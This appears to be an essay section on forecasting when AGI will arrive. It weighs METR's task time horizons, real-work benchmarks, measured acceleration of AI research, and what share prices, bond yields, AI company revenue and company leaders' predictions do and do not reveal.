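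*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year (2,000 hours, or 50 times longer) in about 20 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, this would take more than three years.

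The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. People also outperformed the models at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal writes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, a year after every model had been "clearly below the bar". The update has only a few judgement tasks, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the horizon of a working week is approximate.

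### The critics of the time horizon

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of how hard it is for a machine. They concluded that nobody should use METR's graph to predict what future AI will be able to do.

Fithian (2026) partly tested the first point in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by re-analysing results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose much as METR assumes. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes fairly easily, but the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours was a much greater achievement. Marcus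 and Davis were right about part of the scale, and the early part of the trend probably made progress look too regular.

Their advice against prediction has fared worse. The best model in March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have brought that to six or seven hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Someone who simply extended the graph would have underestimated progress on these tasks.

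Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark's design isn't good enough to justify how much people rely on it. He has since confirmed that he thinks the graph should not change anyone's views at all. One of Transformer's readers replied that the graph clearly contains some information, and that critics would help more by predicting exactly where its results will fail to carry over.

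Most people would have lowered their forecasts of AGI if time horizons had stayed at two hours since 2025. By conservation of expected evidence, the actual rise must therefore be at least some evidence for AGI.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons. If every recorded time is twice what it should be, every horizon is doubled too, but the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several corrections, such as counting people's failed attempts, which raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

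An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. If the true times rose only 6.3-fold (10 to the power of 0.8) whenever the recorded times rose tenfold, a recorded doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 3.6 ÷ 0.8 = 4.5 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out a bias of this general kind, because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger testers. Progress would still be exponential, and faster than the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

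### Has the curve begun to flatten?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted METR's data with an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Their curve reached its steepest point on 6 June 2025. They wrote that data alone could not rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were.

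An S-curve of this type is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the steepest point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the curve passed close to GPT-5, its ceiling was below about 4.6 hours. The paper is dated 5 February 2026. Two weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of Cotra's range for that model, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling.

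METR explains that when growth hasn't yet slowed, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings for a fitted S-curve. Ge and colleagues judged the fit by the squared error in minutes, which gives the few longest time horizons nearly all the weight, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. By the squared-error measure, the S-curve's error was 27 and that of METR's exponential was 340, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the curves were fitted to different targets and aren't directly comparable.

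Their second model is more interesting because it includes a cause. It treats ability as the product of two technologies, basic language models and the "reasoning" training that OpenAI introduced in 2024, each following its own S-curve. The first passed its steepest point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then fell below it. METR's November figures show faster growth instead. The model's premise could still be right, since Ge and colleagues accepted that new breakthroughs might sustain growth. A forecaster who expects exponential progress to continue is assuming that such breakthroughs will keep coming.

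### From clean tasks to real jobs

METR itself makes the strongest criticism of the time horizon, which is that most jobs aren't made up of self-contained tasks that a program can score. It has found that agents do much worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

AI companies' own records now show how large this difference is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October, when staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% of them unaided. The curve above predicts that a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. The 50% horizon in real research therefore looks closer to three hours than to 40.

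The gap between extrapolated and real time horizons is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with the companies' figures for the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. According to Faisal's account of the comparison, the real horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

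Naam discusses the objection that some tasks are impossible. Suppose that 15% of the tasks staff hand over can't be done by anyone, perhaps because a file is missing. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On METR's curve, that makes the 80% horizon 25 times shorter than the 50% horizon for possible tasks, instead of five times shorter. A modest share of impossible tasks could explain a fivefold gap, but not a gap of 33 or 41 times.

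How fast agents are improving at real work is less clear. OpenAI's 46% success rate was up from 23% in March, a 2.9-fold rise in the odds of success. If success falls with task length as steeply as in METR's tests, the horizon grew about 3.4-fold in seven months, doubling about every four months. That is nearly METR's rate, from a much lower starting point. Naam, however, finds that between June and October OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than in the extrapolations. Staff may also hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement.

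*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a much wider range of work. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken the freelancer about 29 hours. Each project comes with the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed and the finished work. The index excludes jobs that required conversations with the client or work in a team. Human judges compare the AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

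In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 had managed it on 99 (41.3%). Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%. With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41% by about six points in either direction, which is too little to explain these differences.

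This is some of the best evidence that AI is also improving where a program can't mark the answers, since a client has to look at an animation to judge it. But 59% of the projects still fell short, even though every project came with a complete brief. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

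### Developers who only felt faster

Companies often report how much time their staff think AI saves them. METR's best-known experiment is a reason to distrust such reports. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.

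Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The tools in that trial are long out of date. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) reported data from late 2025. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The experiment had also become less reliable by then, because many developers withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger.

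METR has since tried comparing AI models with each other, which avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave researchers eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single, clearly defined task, so it can't show how much faster a whole research project would go.

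### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, AGI could arrive much earlier than past progress suggests. In 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research it had handed to AI. Narayanan replied in a September note that handing tasks to AI is not the same as making faster progress.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose AI does 60% of researchers' work, but they spend a third of the time saved checking the results. Their work then takes 60% as long as before. If half of a project's original duration was spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI doesn't shorten the wait, the project still takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% as long, so research is only 1.25 times as fast.

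The amount of code a company writes is a poor guide for similar reasons. In a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa about the speed-up at Anthropic, one reader says AI lets their team test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. Another considers a researcher who spends half their time coding and can't shorten the other half. Faster coding could then at most double the researcher's useful output, so any larger increase in code must include work that nobody would have bothered with before.

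It is better to measure the progress itself, as METR did at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

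Other reasonable analyses of the data put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models put it at 1.4. A reader, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A one-off jump would give less reason to expect further acceleration.

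METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers therefore can't check that evidence, and the report warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are still less worrying than a company's silence would be, because METR saw the evidence and was free to reveal which conclusions depended on redacted material.

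Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs ten more years of progress at the old rate. It would take 5.3 years at 1.9 times that rate, 7.1 years at 1.4 times and 9.1 years at 1.1 times. These figures assume that progress has sped up on everything AGI requires. METR measured mostly well-specified tasks. If AGI also needs judgement that is still improving at the old rate and will take ten years to develop, AGI will still take ten years even if other abilities improve faster.

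The acceleration METR found could also be an early stage of something faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but his confidence that progress will then keep accelerating has risen less. A doubling of speed has already disproved the view that a shortage of computing power would stop AI from helping much at all, though the shortage could still limit progress later. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, it found a substantial improvement on tasks that a program can check, but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

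### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks kinds of evidence from most to least useful for forecasting when AGI will arrive, based on how hard each kind is to stage and how closely it bears on AGI.

| Evidence | How hard it is to stage | How closely it bears on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Paid jobs compared with a professional's work, as in the Remote Labor Index | Hard, because the jobs are fixed and people judge the results | Closely, though it leaves out clients and colleagues |
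| Outside assessment of research speed | Fairly hard, but the company controls access | Closely, if faster research also improves judgement |
| METR's time horizon | Fairly hard, though companies can train on similar tasks | Moderately, since most tasks are technical and clean |
| Randomised trial of people using AI | Very hard | Moderately, since it measures help to people and not replacement of them |
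| Puzzle benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3 | Fairly hard, if outsiders choose the set-up | Somewhat, as a test of learning in new situations |
| Machine-checked proof | Almost impossible | Somewhat, since it covers one field |
| Staff's estimates of their own speed-up | Easy to get wrong, even honestly | Moderately, if the estimates were accurate |
| Selected video | Easy | Usually very little |

Machine-checked proofs rank low even though they are the hardest to fake. Someone who expects the methods behind them to work on other testable tasks, as Yudkowsky does, would rank them higher.

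Employers in many occupations could produce better evidence than anything in the table by giving AI agents whole jobs for a year, with real clients and changing instructions, and comparing the results with those of experienced staff. That would come close to testing the Forecasting Research Institute's definition directly.

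## What investment, share prices and revenue say about timelines

Investors lose money if they are wrong about AI, so a share price is more credible than a promise. But the price combines judgements about how likely a company is to succeed, how large the success would be, how soon it would come and how much of the gain shareholders would keep.

### One price, many probabilities

Suppose investors value an AI company at $1 trillion. Leaving aside interest and risk, that price is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, so very different expectations can produce the same price.

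| What investors expect | Value in trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| A certain payoff of $1 trillion | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| A 10% chance of $10 trillion, otherwise nothing | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| A 60% chance of $0.5 trillion and a 7% chance of $10 trillion, otherwise nothing | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 |

A company could earn any of these payoffs without AGI, by selling excellent tools to people who keep their jobs. AGI could also arrive and leave shareholders with little, for example if competitors gave similar systems away or a government took control of them. Share prices therefore don't show how likely AGI is or how soon it will arrive.

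Some investors may also pay more for AI shares than their average payoff, because the shares would insure them against losses from AI. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. In the model, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household (0.75 to the power of −4), so households will pay extra beforehand for shares that would rise in a leap. A 1% yearly chance of such a leap makes AI shares roughly twice as expensive, relative to their dividends, as other shares. Someone who ignored the value of this insurance would infer far too high a probability of a leap from the price. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns that one of its propositions is wrong, but that proposition is about decisions to block AI, not share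 prices.

### Right about the technology, wrong about the shares

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, and by 1850 they had lost about two thirds of their peak value. Investors were right that railways would transform the country, which already had about 6,000 miles of track by then, but wrong about how much profit the new lines would make.

Investors in the internet made a similar mistake. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and did not recover until 2015. Cisco sold much of the equipment that the internet ran on, as Nvidia now sells the chips that AI runs on. Its yearly revenue tripled in the 25 years after 2000, but its shares did not regain their 2000 peak until December 2025. Cisco's share price in 2000 would have been a good guide to the internet's importance but a poor guide to when the profits would come,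 and AGI forecasters need to predict timing.

Crashes are more likely after sharp rises in share prices. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Greenwood, Shleifer and You searched American records going back to the 1920s and found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares then fell by 40% or more within two years. The chance of such a crash was about 20% when an industry had beaten the market by 50 points, and about 80% when it had beaten the market by 150. Yet average returns after these rises were not unusually low, because some industries kept climbing, so even a very steep rise doesn't prove that investors have overpaid.

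A crash would also be weak evidence about AGI, since railways and the internet both succeeded after their own crashes. Shares sometimes fall on news of AI progress. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost 17% of its value, almost $600 billion, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a much lower cost. Investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips, but cheaper progress is a reason to expect AGI sooner.

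A bad month for AI shares is even weaker evidence than a crash. Higher interest rates, tougher competition or nervous lenders can cause one, so its likelihood ratio should be close to 1. Suppose AI shares lose a tenth of their value in a month, and a forecaster thinks a fall of that size happens in 10% of months if AGI will arrive by 2039 and in 11% if it won't. The ratio is 0.91, which lowers a forecast of 20% to 18.5%. To be consistent, anyone who would lower it much further must also have raised it a good deal in months when shares rose.

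### The argument from interest rates

Share prices depend on which companies end up with the profits. Interest rates affect everyone who saves or borrows, so some economists consider them a better guide to what investors expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. It defines transformative AI as AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or causes human extinction.

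People who expect to be enormously rich in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. In both cases less money is available to lend, so borrowers have to offer more interest. Economists summarise this in a formula:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth in what people consume. The term ρ measures impatience, including the yearly chance of dying, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 1. With growth of 2%, the real rate is 1% + 2% = 3%, and with growth of 30% it is 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but people came to expect a 5% chance of extinction each year, ρ would rise to about 6% and the real rate to about 8%.

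Actual rates were far below these levels. In a forum post of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that the American government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6%, and that Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in 2021. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly mistaken. They also concluded that investors were decisively rejecting timelines of ten years or less.

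Their evidence for the formula comes largely from inflation-linked bonds, whose yields (the yearly return from buying and holding the bond) measure real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth. However, the data cover only a few decades and overlapping periods, and no country in them has experienced growth near 30%.

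### How much a possible transformation would raise rates

The jump from 3% to 31% assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. An investor who only thinks it possible should demand a much smaller increase. Suppose she thinks there is a probability q that, by the time a bond matures, she will be dead or so rich that the money is worth almost nothing to her. The bond is then worth only 1 − q times what it would otherwise be worth to her. If it matures in T years, its annual yield has to rise by about −ln(1 − q) ÷ T to compensate.

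| Chance of transformation before the bond matures | Rise in the 10-year rate, in percentage points | Rise in the 30-year rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 16.1 | 5.4 |

A 50% chance of a transformation within ten years would raise the 10-year rate by about seven percentage points. A rise that large would be obvious, so its absence supports the claim that most investors were rejecting very short timelines. A 20% chance within thirty years would raise the 30-year rate by only 0.7 points, which ordinary events can easily hide. In 2022, for example, the American 10-year real rate rose by more than 2.5 points in nine months for reasons that had little to do with AI.

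Other influences on rates are also strong and disputed. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that policymakers at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, disagree about AI's effect on rates. One governor argued that higher tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing the underlying real rate down.

AGI might not transform growth either. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, even if AI outperformed top humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. With θ at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 3.5% would raise the real interest rate by only 1.5 percentage points. Investors who agreed with these economists could expect AGI within five years and still lend for thirty years at low interest rates.

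### Can informed traders correct the price?

The argument also assumes that prices reflect what the best-informed investors know. Chow and his co-authors reply to doubters that better-informed traders have the most to gain from trading, so prices don't weight every investor's opinion equally. They add that a price can change as soon as news convinces the people who set it, even without many sales. If the yield on a 30-year inflation-linked bond rose from 1.6% to 2.6%, the bond would lose about a quarter of its value, and a trader who had bet against it would make a large profit.

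Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that this trader must collect her winnings while money still matters to her. One of them imagined a machine that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. The money would be worthless to its owner by then, so nobody should buy the machine at any earlier date, except in the hope of reselling it to a more foolish buyer. A bet on rising rates is therefore a bet that other people will become convinced that transformative AI is coming well before it arrives. Traders who already expect it could spend more of their own money instead, but the critic estimated that tens of millions of people would have to do so before interest rates moved.

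This reasoning is strongest if the transformation comes suddenly. If AI improves visibly over several years, other investors may change their minds in time for early traders to enjoy the profit. Another participant in the debate objected that believers in short timelines had already made a lot of money by buying AI shares, which offered better returns than bets on interest rates. He estimated that investors who expected AGI by the 2030s controlled less than $1 trillion. Whenever they pushed share prices up, a much larger group who didn't expect it would sell to them.

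Low interest rates are fairly good evidence that most investors consider early AGI unlikely, but much weaker evidence that a well-informed minority who disagree are wrong. A forecaster who already knows what most investors believe learns little more from the bond market.

### When AI could lower interest rates

The simple formula also leaves out uncertainty. Chow and colleagues give a fuller version for growth that varies around an average, where V is the variance of growth:

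r = ρ + θg − ½θ²V

People who can't tell whether AI will make them rich or ruin them may save more, which would lower real interest rates. Suppose ρ is 1%, θ is 2, and expected growth doubles from 2% to 4% while its standard deviation rises from 2% to 20%. The growth term rises from 4% to 8%, but the uncertainty term, which is subtracted, rises from about 0.1% to 8%, so the real rate falls from 4.9% to 1%.

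Inequality can have the same effect. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the economist Caleb Maresca, whose model includes AI that automates most human labour. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The people who buy safe bonds may not share the gains from growth and may lose their wages, which gives them a strong reason to save. Chow and his co-authors had addressed the inequality objection in 2023, arguing that the wealthy few would dominate the market and would want to save less, and that growth of 30% could not happen without benefiting the whole economy. Their argument is less convincing for growth of 11%.

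### Bond yields around new models

In theory, good news about AI could either raise or lower interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured how bond yields moved around AI model releases in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. Their July 2026 update covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields on American government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it. They started before the release because some outsiders had early access to the models. To check whether chance could explain the results, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

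Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, with an average drop of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. Random dates produced a result this extreme only about 4% of the time over a window of 15 days either side, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. The figure for the 30-day window was 13%, which is not strong evidence.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how forecasts on Metaculus changed. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier. The formula r = ρ + θg predicts the opposite if AI brings explosive growth or extinction.

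If the simple model is right, investors responded to an average release by lowering their forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (catastrophe or limitless plenty) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these changes would add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points. Andrews and Farboodi consider them surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. AI may enrich shareholders at the expense of bond buyers, as in Maresca's model, or enrich wealthy households that save most of their gains.

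Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that the falling yields are bad news for AI optimists. Kung thinks they fell because faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the cost of insuring that debt against default should also have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that cost, Nvidia's share price or the S&P 500.

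Adding more models changes the result. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 models, including 23 open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models, rose by about as much around open ones, and hardly moved overall. He found no meaningful difference between releases where forecasters had moved their AGI dates earlier and those where they had moved them later. Investors may care less about how capable AI is than about who will profit from it, or the release dates may coincide with other events that moved the bond market.

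The study is reasonable evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it doesn't show when they expect AGI. It also weakens the earlier argument from low rates, because if news of faster progress can lower yields, low yields don't show that investors expect slow progress. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not yet shown up in interest rates, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

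### What customers pay for

An AI company's valuation reflects what investors think it might become, but its revenue comes from customers who pay for what the product does now and can cancel next month. Schubert therefore argues that claims of hype are more convincing when applied to valuations than to revenue, since he finds it odd to assume that people who use AI every day are mistaken about its value. He thinks fast revenue growth is perhaps the most direct evidence that AI will become a large share of the economy within ten years.

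Revenue can still overstate how much customers value AI. If a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips, the chipmaker's sales rise without any new demand from the public. An AI company can also sell below cost, and many businesses buy new software to try it out. The best sign of real value is customers who keep paying after the trial, at a price that covers the cost of serving them.

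Revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current monthly revenue times twelve) rose from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion by spring 2026. JoshYou, commenting on Schubert's post, cited a report that it was approaching $45 billion by early May. Software companies' growth usually slows as they get bigger, but Anthropic's had sped up.

Yarrow Bouchard, the discussion's main sceptic, replied that this growth fits several explanations, including an investment bubble and useful but narrow AI that won't lead to AGI soon. Revenue had grown 300-fold in three years. Another three years at that rate would bring it to $9 trillion, and three more to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the size of today's world economy. Growth must slow long before then, and the revenue chart can't show when. Bouchard added that the sandwich chain Jersey Mike's, growing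 at 15% a year, would outgrow the American economy in 30 years, and nobody takes this as a sign that it will invent AGI. (It would actually take more than 60 years, but the point stands.)

Bouchard also used Anthropic's valuation to show that investors did not expect the trend to continue. If they had expected revenue to reach $9 trillion in 2029, valued the company at only one year's revenue and discounted the future by 25% a year, it would have been worth 9 ÷ 1.25³ = $4.6 trillion in 2026. Its valuation in May was below $1 trillion. Even if investors expected the company to be worthless otherwise, they can't have given $9 trillion in revenue more than a 1 in 4.6 chance, or about 22%. At a valuation of five years' revenue, the limit would be about 4%. A valuation can therefore set only an upper limit on the probability investors give to an outcome that would make shareholders rich.

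JoshYou answered that the argument didn't rely on the trend continuing forever, because language models earn more as they become more useful, and at some level of revenue they would have to be doing much of the world's work. He thought revenue of $10 trillion or more, with progress still continuing, would be a strong sign of AGI or something close to it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Jersey Mike's, because selling more sandwiches doesn't make a sandwich shop better at other jobs.

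Another participant tried to estimate the threshold. If the world spends about $35 trillion a year on knowledge work, and AI is worth about six times what customers pay for it, AI would replace all of that work at a revenue of about $6 trillion a year (35 ÷ 6). He thought even $1–3 trillion with strong growth would be fairly strong evidence for AGI. The multiple of six is the weakest part of this estimate, because he took it from an AI system's answer. If AI were worth only twice its price, the threshold would be $17.5 trillion.

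The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they have different amounts of revenue in mind. A very good tool for programmers could earn Anthropic's $45 billion, which is under 1% of the $6 trillion threshold. According to JoshYou, the leading companies of the internet and smartphone eras reached about $1 trillion a year in revenue without AGI. Several trillion dollars would be much harder to explain without AI that does a large part of many people's jobs.

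Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. She thinks AI revenue has a 40% chance of passing $3 trillion in 2030 if AGI will arrive by then, and an 8% chance if it won't. Passing $3 trillion would have a likelihood ratio of 5 (40% ÷ 8%) and raise her forecast to 56%. Falling short would have a likelihood ratio of 0.65 (60% ÷ 92%) and lower it to 14%. If revenue did pass $3 trillion, she should raise her forecast by more if it came from many occupations, and by less if most of it came from software development.

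Bouchard offered a test that would resolve sooner, a bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. Revenue would reach roughly that level if the three-year trend continued. If Bouchard won, growth would have slowed, but revenue could still have risen a lot. For example, $150 billion would be more than three times the figure for May 2026.

### Money as a cause of progress

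Investment can bring AGI nearer even if the investors' reasons are poor. An investor who buys shares because of a misleading video still pays for computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, but this depends on spending rising 2.5-fold a year, so a crash could slow progress considerably.

Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's best systems use.

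| What happens to spending | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps rising 2.5-fold a year | 11.25-fold | 2.9 |
| It stays level | 4.5-fold | 4.6 |
| It halves at once, then stays level | 4.5-fold | 5.1 |
| It halves, and algorithms improve only twofold a year instead of threefold | 3-fold | 6.9 |

The last row allows for researchers having less computing power for experiments. In this example a crash delays AGI by two to four years, which matters much more to someone who expects AGI by 2030 than to someone who expects it in the 2050s. If AGI needs a million times as much effective compute, the delays are about twice as long. If it needs a discovery that more computing power can't supply, a crash might hardly delay it, and could even speed it up if researchers turned to neglected ideas.

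Forecasters should not count the same money twice. Someone whose forecast already assumes that spending will rise 2.5-fold a year should change it only if spending departs from that path, not when companies announce that they are spending as expected. For the same reason, she should lower her forecast after a crash mainly according to how much computing power companies cancel. A fall in share prices that leaves their building plans unchanged would delay AGI very little.

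Some of what the money bought would also survive a crash. Trains ran for decades on track laid in the 1840s, even though many of its investors were ruined. AI chips become outdated much faster. If the same money buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, after five years it buys 1.5⁵, or 7.6 times, as much. Bankrupt data centres could give researchers cheap computing for a few years, but computing power would keep growing at the old rate only with new spending.

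## How to discount predictions by company leaders

The people who raise this money also make the most widely reported AGI forecasts. They know things outsiders don't, such as how their unreleased models perform. For example, anyone at Anthropic who knew about Alpöge's work with Claude could have predicted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis far better than public forecasters did.

Leaders also gain from predicting that AGI will arrive soon. Investors pay more for a company that seems close to AGI, good researchers want to work there, and governments ask its leaders for advice.

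Suppose a leader's private results are encouraging with probability 0.6 if AGI will arrive by 2039 and 0.3 if it won't. A candid leader announces an early date 95% of the time when the results are encouraging and 10% of the time when they aren't. A promoter does so 95% and 80% of the time. The likelihood ratios of their announcements are:

Candid leader: (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10) = 0.61 ÷ 0.355 = 1.72

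Promoter: (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80) = 0.89 ÷ 0.845 = 1.05

The candid leader's announcement raises a forecast from 20% to 30%, and the promoter's raises it from 20% to 21%, although both leaders saw the same results. A leader's knowledge helps listeners only if the leader would have made a different announcement after seeing worse results.

### The case against deferring to insiders

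In December 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor urged people, especially journalists and policymakers, to stop deferring to industry insiders about the future. News reports had just revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were having trouble with their next models. Company leaders who had promised that bigger models would keep improving were now promoting "inference scaling", letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The sudden change suggested that these leaders had been guessing like everyone else.

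Narayanan and colleagues accept that insiders have private information, but think it puts them at most a few months ahead, because many companies are close to the frontier and some publish their models. They don't think technical expertise helps much either. Universities have plenty of it, extending a trend takes little skill, and the outcome also depends on business and social questions, such as whether the public will tolerate experiments on its roads. Insiders had long hinted that they knew alarming things, but when whistleblowers came forward, most relied on the same speculation as outsiders.

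Their example of a bad incentive is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He promoted scaling while OpenAI needed money for it. He later founded a company with much less computing power, and then said that the age of scaling was over. Each position suited his interests at the time, so a listener learns little from either, though both could be true.

The strongest reply starts from the critics' concession that insiders have a few months' lead. A four-month lead covers two thirds of a six-month forecast but only a ninth of a three-year one, so insiders should be much better at predicting the near future than the distant future. Recent results fit this. Todd found that over 18 months company leaders were only a little too optimistic, while most other groups expected too little progress. He also credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people to predict AI's leap in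 mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast, made in July 2025, "pure fantasy".

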